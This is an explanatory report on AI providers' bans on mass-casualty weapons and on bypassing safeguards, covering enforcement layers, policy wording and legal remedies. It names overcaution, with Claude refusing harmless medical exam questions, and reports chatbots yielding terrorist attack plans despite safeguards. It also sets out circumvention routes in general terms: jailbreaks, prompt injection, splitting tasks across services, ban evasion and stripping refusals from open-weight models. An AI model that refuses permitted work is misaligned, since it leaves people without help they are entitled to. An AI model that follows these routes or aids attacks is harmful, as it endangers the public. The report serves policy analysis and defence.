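# Bans on using AI for mass-casualty weapons and other dangerous activity, and how well they hold against people who try to get around them

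## What the bans are and what getting around them means

Companies that offer artificial intelligence to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), publish lists of prohibited uses, usually called usage policies or acceptable use policies. These policies cover terrorism, violence and malicious software, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic also name weapons. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers and explains how they become binding. The developer writes the policy into its terms of service, or into the copyright licence that accompanies a downloadable model. The policy also gives the developer the right to punish a breach, for instance by limiting how many questions a user can ask or by closing the account.

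The most serious bans on the lists cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which can kill on a large scale. The abbreviation becomes CBRNE when explosives are included. Building such a weapon is already a serious crime in most countries, so whether a contract term against it adds anything depends on what the providers have built to enforce it.

### Two separate rules

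A usage policy normally contains two easily confused prohibitions. One forbids dangerous uses, such as developing a weapon. The other, the anti-circumvention clause, forbids bypassing the provider's safeguards, the technical measures that stop or limit harmful use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers weapons under their own heading, and covers bypassing guardrails and returning after a ban under a separate heading for platform abuse. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also separates the two, with dangerous activities in one part and the circumvention of safety filters in another. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) includes both as separate items in a single list.

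A person can break either rule without breaking the other. Someone who openly asks a chatbot for help with a bomb, and gets it because the safeguards failed, has broken the weapons rule but not the rule against circumvention. A hobbyist with no harmful plan who jailbreaks a chatbot (finds input that makes it give an answer its developer trained it to refuse) just to see whether it can be done has broken the rule against circumvention, unless the provider agreed beforehand. That rule also catches some people who do useful work, such as outside researchers who look for flaws. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that developers promise not to sue these researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy.

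The second rule is easier for the provider to enforce. Intent is hard to prove from a chat log, but an attempt to disable a filter is often plain from the log itself, so the provider can act without first deciding whether the user was writing a novel or planning to poison someone. However, Anthropic tells its users that being blocked by a safeguard does not by itself indicate a violation.

### One forbidden request, layer by layer

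Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. The customer accepted a contract banning this when they signed up, perhaps without reading it, but the contract doesn't stop the request from reaching the chatbot.

Klyman distinguishes the usage policy, which governs the user, from the "model behavior policy", which governs the model. Developers enforce the second partly by training the model to refuse. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to continue discussing violence for factual, historical or preventive reasons without operational detail. But NIST warned in January 2025 that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if an adversary reframes them.

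Classifiers are separate models that check requests to the main model or its answers, and flag or block those that look forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as prompted or specially trained versions of Claude, each of which detects one type of violation. Several can run at once. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer toward something harmless. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from answering at all. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so they have to use little compute. They also have to avoid interfering with innocent conversations.

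Some misuse shows only across many messages. To find it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries. OpenAI monitors behaviour as well as content, using classifiers, blocklists and other tools. When these tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff read it in context and decide whether the user broke the rules or may be about to commit violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether they can drop it. Google's help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also describes automated systems and human review, and it lists attempts to get around safety protections among the things Google looks for.

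If the reviewers conclude that the customer broke the rules, the provider can respond with varying severity. Anthropic's responses range from a warning, through throttled or limited use, to suspension and termination. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones, and it considers appeals. Most of its bans involve only the company and the user, but OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It doesn't require the user to have specified a target, a means and a time. A provider could also sue the customer for breach of contract.

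Only some of these layers stop anything directly. Refusals and classifiers can withhold an answer. Suspending or closing an account stops further requests from that account but cannot take back answers the user has already read, so it works much better against someone who needs weeks of help than against someone who needs one answer. Monitoring and human review stop nothing on their own, but they help the provider identify whom to act against. Contracts, warnings and lawsuits attach consequences to the conduct, which deter only people who expect those consequences and care about them. A police referral cannot take back an answer either, but officers can stop the person if they arrive in time.

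Because every layer misses some bad requests, the usual advice is to use several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, recommends this under the name "defence-in-depth". But the layers' failures probably overlap. A request worded innocently enough to get past the chatbot will often get past a classifier too, especially when the classifier is a version of the same model. If two hypothetical layers each missed one bad request in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent, but probably more if they overlapped.

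### Why mass-casualty weapons get stricter treatment

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be, and it advises developers to consider a wider margin of safety where a harm is more severe or less certain. This applies to CBRN weapons, whose potential harm is both severe and uncertain. A provider can tolerate some spam because it can find and close the accounts responsible and adjust its filter. But if its safeguards fail even once against someone developing a pathogen that spreads from person to person, the result could be a catastrophe, and closing the account afterwards would do very little to limit it.

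In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, although its tests had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the danger threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* gives mixed evidence on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available sources. One study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they used small samples and weaker models. Some experts also argue that equipment, regulated materials and laboratory work still hold novices back,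 and NIST says that controls on physical materials may matter more to the real-world risk than the model does.

Strict bans can block legitimate work, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An explanation of the weak points in a country's defences against biological attack is useful both to the official who has to repair them and to an attacker, and the two may ask for it in the same words. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traces misuse to generative AI's difficulty distinguishing harmless requests from malicious ones.

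Safeguards can block harmless requests as well as miss harmful ones. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model refused medical board exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, along with standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. Testing from outside the company could not show whether its biology and chemistry classifier caused the refusals. If it did, it was blocking material far from its declared target of content that could give real help to malicious actors.

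Under verified access, a provider loosens its safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions. This saves honest specialists a good deal of trouble, but it also gives others a reason to steal verified accounts.

### The determined misuser and the ways around

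As Klyman points out, most users are not bad actors and have no interest in generating forbidden content, so they may follow a policy even if nobody enforces it, and companies will mostly comply because they fear the legal risk. The hard case is the determined misuser, who knows the rule, intends the harm and will spend time or money to get past obstacles. Losing a chatbot subscription is a small penalty for someone prepared to commit mass murder.

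A determined attacker may not be a skilled one. An obstacle that takes a well-funded team an afternoon to overcome may stop an amateur altogether, so NIST treats misuse risk as depending partly on the attacker's motivation, resources and constraints. These differences also make tests of safeguards hard to interpret, because the testers may have less time than a real attacker, or less access to equipment and niche expertise. NIST lists the difficulty of imitating attackers among the main challenges in the field.

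Circumvention, in the sense of getting forbidden help despite the safeguards, takes four general forms.

The simplest way around a ban is to disguise the purpose of a request, as when a person planning harm gives an innocent reason for asking. Jailbreaks also count as disguise because they work by deceiving the model. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across most forbidden questions. Disguise targets the model's refusal and the classifiers, the two layers that can withhold an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* found that by early 2026 such attacks had become harder but still sometimes succeeded.

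A patient user can instead spread the task over several chats or services, so that no single conversation contains the whole plan. Each question may then be one that a provider would be right to answer. The natural defence is to monitor each account across chats, but if the user sends half of the questions to a competitor, neither company can see the whole plan unless they share information.

Other methods target the account controls instead of the model. In ban evasion, someone whose account the provider has closed returns through a new, borrowed, stolen or resold account. Providers prohibit much of this. Anthropic forbids customers to give access to a person it has banned or to resell Claude through unauthorised channels, and OpenAI requires its approval for any service that passes direct access to its models on to third parties. Ban evasion undoes account closure, the main penalty a provider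 can impose by itself.

In the last form, a user downloads an open-weight model and retrains it until it no longer refuses. Anyone can download such a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it without the provider's servers. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. The provider has no account to close, cannot recall the model, and usually cannot tell that anyone has retrained it, so the text of the licence is the only layer that remains.

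Hosted chatbots do have technical safeguards, but these fail often enough to matter. GAO wrote in 2025 that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that federal investigators had developed detailed attack plans despite the safeguards on four leading chatbots. A written ban might still help in such cases, because it gives the provider grounds for closing an account and helps set the target for training. Klyman documents that developers filter their data and train their models with their policies in mind. But a company could train the same refusals without a ban in the contract, and Klyman also sees these policies as a way to shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user. A fair test would compare two providers with identical refusals, classifiers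 and reviewers, only one of which has a written ban, to see what the ban prevents that a determined misuser could do at the other.

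## What the written policies forbid

Anthropic's weapons ban is more detailed than those of its main competitors, and the company keeps old versions of its policy online, so the policy is the easiest to examine clause by clause and trace from year to year. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Individual users accept the policy by using Claude, because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make it part of the contract.

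### Anthropic's weapons clauses

Anthropic forbids using Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons of any kind, explosives, or anything else built to deliver lethal or destructive force. Separate clauses forbid using it for software that aims or fires weapons, or to mount weapons on drones and other vehicles. Another forbids illegal trade in weapons and attempts to get around licensing or export controls.

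Apart from that clause on trade, the weapons section applies whether or not the activity is legal. Even a licensed arms manufacturer may not use Claude to design a missile. But Anthropic does not exclude any industry, so the manufacturer could still use Claude to draft invoices.

The clause on CBRN weapons forbids designing, making, acquiring, testing or deploying such a weapon, or planning to deploy one. It also covers explosive devices, precursors (the ingredients of a weapon), delivery mechanisms, and critical technology such as the production of fissile material. The ban on planning matters because someone who already has a dangerous substance may want help only with the attack.

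The last clause covers the pathogens and toxic chemicals themselves. Users may not modify, design or test these agents to change how lethal, transmissible or virulent they are, how long they persist in the environment, or how well they resist detection or medical countermeasures. An agent that resists countermeasures could make a country's stockpile of vaccines, drugs and antidotes useless after an attack.

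Read literally, this clause also covers work that has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic forbids users to "adjust" virulence, which researchers do when they weaken a virus to make a vaccine. Anthropic expressly exempts authorised research in the computer security section, but not in the weapons section. A vaccine developer therefore has to trust Anthropic to read the clause sensibly. Verified access would loosen the safeguards for that developer, but nothing in the policy suggests that it changes the ban.

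Anthropic's policy covers other dangerous activity under separate headings. It bars users from disrupting power grids, water treatment plants or medical devices, creating malicious software, giving material support to terrorists, or facilitating any act of violence against people, animals or property. The last rule would cover a planned attack with a kitchen knife or a truck.

### Anthropic's clauses on circumvention

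The main clause in the section on platform abuse forbids users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with Claude's guardrails without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Anthropic gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as its two examples. Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material the model will read.

Most of the other clauses concern accounts. Users may not run several accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and they may not automate account creation. Banned users may not return through a new or existing account. The section also covers stolen payment methods, access from regions Anthropic does not serve, and unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

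Anthropic also forbids using Claude to get around the guardrails of other companies' platforms, though it lists this rule under fraud. Someone who has Claude write a jailbreak for a competitor's chatbot therefore breaks Anthropic's rules as well as the competitor's.

The clauses on platform abuse don't address a user who splits a task between Claude and another company's model. The clause on returning after a ban depends on Anthropic recognising the person. Someone who comes back with a new name and a new payment card clearly breaches it, but Anthropic may not be able to tell.

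### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, covered weapons in one line of a list that also included sports betting. That line banned designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and other systems designed to harm or kill people. The policy had no clause on jailbreaking or on returning after a ban. The closest rule was one against interfering with Anthropic's products.

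By June 2024 Anthropic had added both clauses. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that the company also renamed the document and merged its separate rules for consumers and businesses. The rule on weapons hardly changed and still did not name CBRN weapons.

Anthropic's 2024 policy prohibited bypassing a restriction only if the purpose was to make the model produce harmful output. The current policy lists harmful output as just one example of what a prohibited bypass might involve. In 2024, a hobbyist who bypassed a restriction to get something harmless could have argued that this broke no rule, but that argument no longer works.

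Anthropic added an express ban on CBRN weapons in the version of its usage policy that it announced on 15 August 2025 and put into force a month later. The wording, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbade users to synthesise or develop these weapons, "high-yield explosives" or the precursors of either. It also forbade changes that would help a weapon escape detection or defeat medical countermeasures. Other new clauses covered delivery and getting around regulatory controls. Anthropic's announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), covered hacking, political content, law enforcement and consumer-facing uses, but did not mention the weapons change. Anthropic described the announcement as a summary of only some of the revisions.

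The 2023 wording already seems to have forbidden every mass-casualty weapon that the 2025 wording forbade. A nerve agent, for example, was already a dangerous material designed to kill people. Anthropic had also introduced extra technical safeguards against these weapons before it changed the wording, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The more specific wording changed nothing for determined misusers, who were breaking the rules under either version, but it probably helps the people who work with the policy. A reviewer can cite an exact clause when closing an account, and an engineer has a clearer list of what a classifier should detect.

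The November 2026 revision broadened the bans in several places. The CBRN clause, which had covered synthesis and development, now also lists testing, deployment and planning deployment. The ban on explosives is no longer limited to high-yield devices. The revision also added lethality, transmissibility, virulence and environmental persistence to the list of properties that users may not alter, which already included detection and countermeasures.

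Anthropic has also lowered the threshold for penalties. In 2023 it reserved the right to act if it discovered a violation, and in 2024 if it learned of one. It may now act if it suspects that a user may have violated the policy. This could matter more in practice than the changes to the weapons list, because providers can rarely prove intent. It also gives innocent users fewer grounds to contest a penalty.

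### Other providers' texts

The table compares Anthropic's policy with those of five other American providers. Microsoft's text is the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers of its AI services. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) governs Grok, the chatbot developed by xAI, and replaces a policy published under xAI's name. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, is undated.

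| Provider and date of text | Weapons named | Planning covered | Anti-circumvention clause | Exception for authorised testing | Stated penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | All weapons; CBRN and explosive devices in detail | Yes, for deployment of CBRN weapons and explosive devices | Yes | Yes, with prior authorisation | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension, termination |
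| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Conventional weapons and CBRNE | Not by name; bans weapons use, terrorism and violence | Yes | Implied: bans only "unsolicited" safety testing | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | None | Not by name; bans facilitating terrorism and violence | Yes | None for testing; possible exceptions for science, education, art and public benefit | None in the policy; a help page lists restrictions |
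| Meta, Llama 3, undated | Guns and illegal weapons; military and nuclear uses | Yes, for activities that risk death or injury | No | No | None in the policy |
| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction | Not by name; bans critically harming human life | Yes | Yes, for an official red team or with written consent | Action up to suspension or termination |
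| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | None | Not by name; bans aid to terrorist causes | No general clause | Yes, within its penetration-testing rules | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion |

A short or vague policy can still be strict. OpenAI's weapons rule covers development, procurement and use in ten words, which the November 2026 revision kept unchanged from the October 2025 version. Google's policy names no weapon, but it forbids instructions for synthesising illegal substances and anything that facilitates terrorism. Microsoft forbids any use that can inflict harm on individuals, organisations or society. Asking any of these companies' models for a chemical weapon would break that company's rules.

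Meta's rules on removing safeguards vary by model. The Llama 3 policy has no clause against it, so someone who strips out the model's refusals and does nothing else may not have broken the policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids removing safeguards, and it also names the American statutes that implement the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The policy for Chameleon, another Meta model, has a similar clause against circumventing safeguards.

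Providers differ more in how they treat people who test safeguards. OpenAI lists unsolicited safety testing as a separate violation from circumvention, so a researcher can break that rule without bypassing any safeguard. SpaceXSI requires written consent, where xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* had called for the company's "official blessing". Microsoft lets customers test its generative AI services within its rules for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), but they may use harmful output from the tests only for internal evaluation and reporting.

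NIST recommends that providers promise not to sue or restrict researchers who act in good faith. None of the six texts includes this promise, although a provider may make it in a separate document. These clauses probably constrain researchers more than attackers, because researchers work under their own names and want to publish.

Users who break these rules mostly risk losing access to the service. Google's penalty may be the heaviest, because the company can restrict a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and files. It reserves this for repeated violations and allows appeals. Search Engine Journal quoted the terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, in January 2025. They allow the company to issue a warning, set a deadline for correction, restrict functions, suspend use, close the account and forbid the person to register again. DeepSeek decides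 for itself whether a violation has occurred, and it reserves the right to report suspected crimes to the authorities.

All of these companies write that they "may" or "could" impose a penalty, or reserve the right to do so, but none commits to imposing one. Readers cannot tell from the policies whether a provider has ever closed an account over a weapons request, how many violations it misses, or whether any user has dropped a plan because of the rules. In the table, a provider with a strict policy and no reviewers would look as good as one with a large enforcement team.

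### What Klyman's comparison found

Klyman's 2024 study is still a useful record of these policies when they were new. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions on use across the 30 developers, which varied widely in how many and what kinds they imposed. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Klyman concluded that enforcement was difficult, and that very strict enforcement could hinder outside researchers and block beneficial uses.

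The study also shows how a written ban can affect a model's behaviour, with two examples in which a company's list of forbidden uses matched what it trained or tested the model to refuse. Meta's technical report on Llama 2, an earlier downloadable model, lists terrorism and other crimes among the risks that the company tried to reduce when it trained the model on human feedback. The listed risks correspond to the prohibitions in Llama 2's licence. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for excessive refusals, it counted the cases in which the model wrongly treated a harmless request as a violation of the usage policy. Refusals are a more plausible way to stop a determined misuser than the contract itself, since they work on people who have never read the policy.

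The match is only partial, because developers also train models to behave in ways that no policy requires of users. Klyman gives the example of a model trained to answer politely even though its users are free to generate rude text. Model cards, the documents that describe a model on its release, often list uses that the developer considers out of scope. Unlike a usage policy, a model card is not an enforceable contract, so a user who ignores the list has not necessarily broken any rule.

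Most of the policies have changed since 2024, and Anthropic has replaced its own at least twice. ConductAtlas now automates part of Klyman's work by checking 343 platforms for changes. The policy texts it captures are a better guide than its summaries. A model writes the summaries, and the service warns that no person has read them. The summary of Anthropic's November 2026 revision, for example, describes the ban on weapons development as new, although Anthropic had banned the design of weapons in 2023.

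### Passing the rules on

Many people use a model through another company's product and never see the provider's policy. The provider has no direct relationship with these users, so it tries to bind them to its policy through that company.

Anthropic's policy defines users to include the end users of any product that integrates Claude. It also makes the people who build or deploy agents (software that acts on its own through browsers and other tools) responsible for what those agents do.

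Other companies' software uses Meta's Model API to send requests to Meta's models. The API's August 2026 terms, captured by ConductAtlas, make developers responsible for their end users' compliance with the law and Meta's terms. Developers must require users to follow both and must not knowingly help them break either. The terms also incorporate a separate acceptable use policy for the API.

Microsoft's code of conduct requires technical and procedural safeguards from customers as well as promises. Customers must put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, take measures to detect fraudulent behaviour when people create accounts, authenticate users properly, and give users a way to report abuse. The code names no weapons, but if customers comply, these safeguards should hinder a determined misuser more than a list of forbidden weapons would.

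A company that builds on other companies' AI models can state its rules simply by linking to theirs. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is a short table of the providers behind the software company's AI features, with links to their policies. It lists Microsoft's code of conduct and acceptable use policy for the OpenAI models Optro reaches through Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI's policy for those it gets from OpenAI directly. The written rules a customer is pointed to can therefore depend on which company provides access to a model, even when the developer is the same.

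Intermediaries also make violations harder to detect. When a customer uses Meta's models on another company's hosting platform, Meta does not receive the prompts or the answers, according to a later ConductAtlas *Provision record*. Meta therefore has to rely on the host to spot forbidden requests. The same record describes a rule Meta introduced in September 2026 that bars developers from sharing their access keys, or reselling access through aggregators and proxies, without written permission.

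OpenAI once dealt with this problem by checking developers' applications in advance. Its changelog shows that it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and the following month it replaced registration with monitoring for violations. Since November 2026 it has again required one group to get prior approval, the intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. With prior approval, OpenAI can block a reseller it distrusts before any request arrives, whereas with monitoring it can catch misuse only as it happens or afterwards.

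### Customers who can negotiate

Ordinary customers must accept the published restrictions, but governments may get different ones. Anthropic's policy lets the company adapt the restrictions by contract to the public mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. The clause had the same wording in June 2024.

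The clause leaves every prohibition open to negotiation, including the one on CBRN weapons. Anthropic may not intend to relax that ban for anyone, but the public text leaves the decision to its judgement. A reader of the policy also cannot tell which restrictions bind a particular agency, because those are in the agency's own contract.

By contrast, OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless it has reviewed and approved them. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI also sets limits for every such customer, including requirements to preserve human judgement over the use of force.

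On 27 February 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The department then signed with OpenAI, after rejecting what Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, calls Anthropic's stricter terms. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), OpenAI claimed that its agreement had stronger guardrails than Anthropic's and criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that comparison, and Glover reports that critics doubted the protections in OpenAI's contract.

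## What contract and other law can do against someone who breaks the rules

OpenAI criticised its rivals for relying on usage policies, which courts have had little chance to test. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that providers had suspended some accounts, but no model developer had sought damages or a court order against a user for breaking its terms. Lawyers therefore have to reason from other disputes, mostly about companies that copy data from websites, and from one lawsuit Microsoft brought against people who had broken into its AI service.

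### From the sign-up page to a breach

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but most American courts require little to find agreement. The company must give users reasonable notice that terms exist, usually through a conspicuous link, and users can be bound without reading them. Henderson and Lemley found that many AI companies had begun to meet this standard by late 2024. Anthropic made people accept its terms to create an account, and ChatGPT's home page had a visible link.

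*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) analyses the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of an EU consumer. People must accept such terms before they can use the service, but often do not understand them. Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that providers can also change the terms unilaterally. A judge might have some sympathy for an ordinary customer caught out by an obscure clause, but someone determined to misuse the service could expect none, because they know the provider forbids using it for weapons.

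A bigger gap is that contract terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. In October 2024, anyone could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. Earlier that year, a California court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had breached Meta's terms by collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could do this without logging in. Someone who uses a stolen account, or who reads a forbidden answer that a customer has posted online, has not accepted the terms either.

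Even if the user agreed to the policy, the provider in a civil case has to show that the user more likely than not broke it. The chat log helps, and a person who asks outright for a nerve agent has plainly broken the rule. But a judge may not recognise a series of dual-use questions as weapons development. Anthropic can close an account on suspicion alone, so it would need this proof only if it sought a further remedy against the user.

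Whether a user has breached a provider's terms also depends on what those terms cover. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) discusses people who used Grok to make sexual images of women and children. The images of children breached xAI's terms, but the company had none specifically about intimate images of adults made without their consent, even though British law already covered such images. Weapons policies are less likely to have gaps like this, because even the vaguest ones forbid helping terrorists or harming people.

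### What the provider could win

Closing the account is the quickest remedy and needs no court. For anything else the provider has to sue.

Contract damages compensate the suing party for its own losses. If a user asks Claude about nerve agents, Anthropic loses some computing time and perhaps, if the incident becomes public, some of its reputation. The main losses from an attack would fall on the people it injured, who have no contract with the attacker (some families have sued OpenAI instead). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes legal limits that can reduce the damages for breaching a platform's terms to zero, or close enough that a researcher might accept the risk. An attacker could also decide that the risk is acceptable.

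Even a large award is worth only what the provider can collect. The provider cannot serve court papers on someone it cannot identify, and it will struggle to collect from a defendant who lives abroad or has no money. An attacker who expects to die in the attack has no reason to care about a judgment.

A provider could also ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop. Anyone who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court, but that is a minor threat to someone already risking life in prison. Injunctions are more useful against the businesses an attacker depends on, such as the company that registers a website's address, because they usually obey.

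### Why the threat deters so little

In the simplest model of deterrence, people weigh what they would gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If a user has a one-in-ten chance of losing a subscription that costs $20 a month, the expected penalty is about $2. If the contract instead set damages at $1 million and the provider had a one-in-a-hundred chance of identifying the user and winning, the expected penalty would be $10,000. But a user who has only $500 can lose no more than that, which reduces the expected penalty to $5.

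Insolvency therefore limits the size of the penalty, and anonymity reduces the chance of being caught. However likely a penalty is, it does not deter someone who plans to die before it can be imposed.

Contract terms work better against people with something to lose. A company that has built its product on Claude would suffer badly if Anthropic cut it off, and so would a professional who uses Claude every day. Henderson and Lemley also cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a legal scholar, showing that people feel they ought to keep a contract even when the law would not enforce it. This feeling probably reduces casual violations, but someone planning a mass killing has already set aside much stronger obligations.

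Providers can't do much about the size of the penalty, so they would do better to raise the chance of catching people, which they do through monitoring.

### A clause as authority to act

A contract clause that deters nobody may still be useful, because it gives the provider authority to monitor for violations, cut off the people responsible and sue them.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from its lawsuit over the break-in, describes how Microsoft handles abuse of the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft stores requests and answers for up to 30 days so that software can flag possible abuse for employees to review. If they confirm it, Microsoft emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem, but customers can lose access for severe or repeated abuse. The terms also let some approved customers turn off abuse monitoring because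 their data is sensitive, and Microsoft then stores none of their requests.

This is a better argument for having terms than deterrence is, but it does not show that a provider needs a specific ban on weapons. Henderson and Lemley note that a company can generally refuse to serve anyone, even on a site that requires no login. Written permission is still useful, because a paying business might contest a sudden loss of service and any customer might object to strangers reading their private conversations. But a general term allowing the provider to monitor use and close accounts would give it most of that permission without mentioning weapons. A specific ban mainly makes closing an account easier to explain and defend.

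### Henderson and Lemley's case against relying on the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce many of these terms, partly because AI companies probably don't own the copyright in what they supply. A company that sells ordinary software does own the copyright, so a customer who breaks certain conditions of the licence infringes it. But American copyright law requires a human author, so an AI developer is unlikely to own its model's answers, and most developers disclaim ownership anyway. The model's weights also come from an automated process, and they are probably too functional for copyright to protect.

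That leaves contract law, where copyright causes a second problem. Federal law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, even when copyright does not protect the material. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule against Genius, a lyrics website that had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. In 2024 Judge Alsup in California dismissed similar claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, objecting that X was using mass contracts to build a private copyright system. Other courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which held that a contract claim differs from a copyright claim because it requires an agreement. The result may therefore depend on where the provider sues.

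Henderson and Lemley also doubt that AI companies want to bring these cases. Many trained their models on data copied from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. If a company persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly, the ruling would help anyone who wants to sue the company for violating their website's terms.

The copyright argument is strongest against terms that forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competitor, and much weaker against a weapons ban. Courts often allow a contract claim if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley accept that rules protecting public safety may qualify, especially if they are specific and have little to do with copying. They imagine OpenAI suing a group that used ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it was suing over the harmful use and the damage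 to its own interests, not over copied text. The same argument would be easier to make about a chemical weapon.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) partly answers Henderson and Lemley's wider scepticism about website terms. Atkinson argues that when an AI company's software copies a web page whose terms forbid copying, the company has actual notice of those terms and courts should enforce them. On that reasoning, someone who has read a weapons ban and ignores it would have little excuse. Atkinson wrote about companies that copy websites, though, and did not set out to rebut Henderson and Lemley. The argument also doesn't help a provider if the defendant cannot be found or cannot pay. For a determined misuser, these practical obstacles matter far more than copyright does.

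Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, since companies write their terms to suit themselves and may first enforce the ones that protect their business. They cite San Francisco's city attorney, who sued website owners for using altered image models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The developers of those models had terms that would have prohibited this, but did not sue. Criminal law already covers biological and chemical weapons, so their advice would change little there.

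They are also less pessimistic about companies that keep their models on their own servers, because these companies can enforce their terms without going to court, by deleting a violator's account. They think the terms for open-weight models may give people a false sense of security.

### When a bypass is hacking

A provider that cannot rely on its contract may turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. It covers people who enter a computer without authorisation and those who "exceed authorized access", and victims can sue under it. For years many courts let website owners use the Act against people who had only broken the site's terms.

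The Supreme Court ruled out most uses of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who break a system's usage rules in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people with lawful access to a system do not exceed that access by using the system for a forbidden purpose. They exceed it only if they enter a part of the system that is closed to them.

Henderson and Lemley argue that, on this reading, a customer who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has not hacked it, because the customer got past no password and only asked a question that the model should have refused. Some other scholars think a trained refusal might close off part of a model, so that a jailbreak would count as unauthorised entry. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch. They also think the Act does not cover someone who removes a filter from a downloaded model, because the developer has already handed over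 the whole model. A classifier on the provider's servers is a harder case, because it is a separate barrier that the user has no right to alter.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much more useful against people who log in with someone else's credentials. Henderson and Lemley expect claims over bypassed logins to do better because courts have dealt with many of them. The Act is probably not suited to cases where a paying customer disguises a request, though these may be more dangerous.

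### Section 1201 and AI guardrails

Section 1201 of American copyright law, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption on a film, or to supply tools made for this purpose. Because the section protects copyright rather than public safety, it may not cover jailbreaking, even though jailbreaking sounds like the kind of circumvention Congress had in mind.

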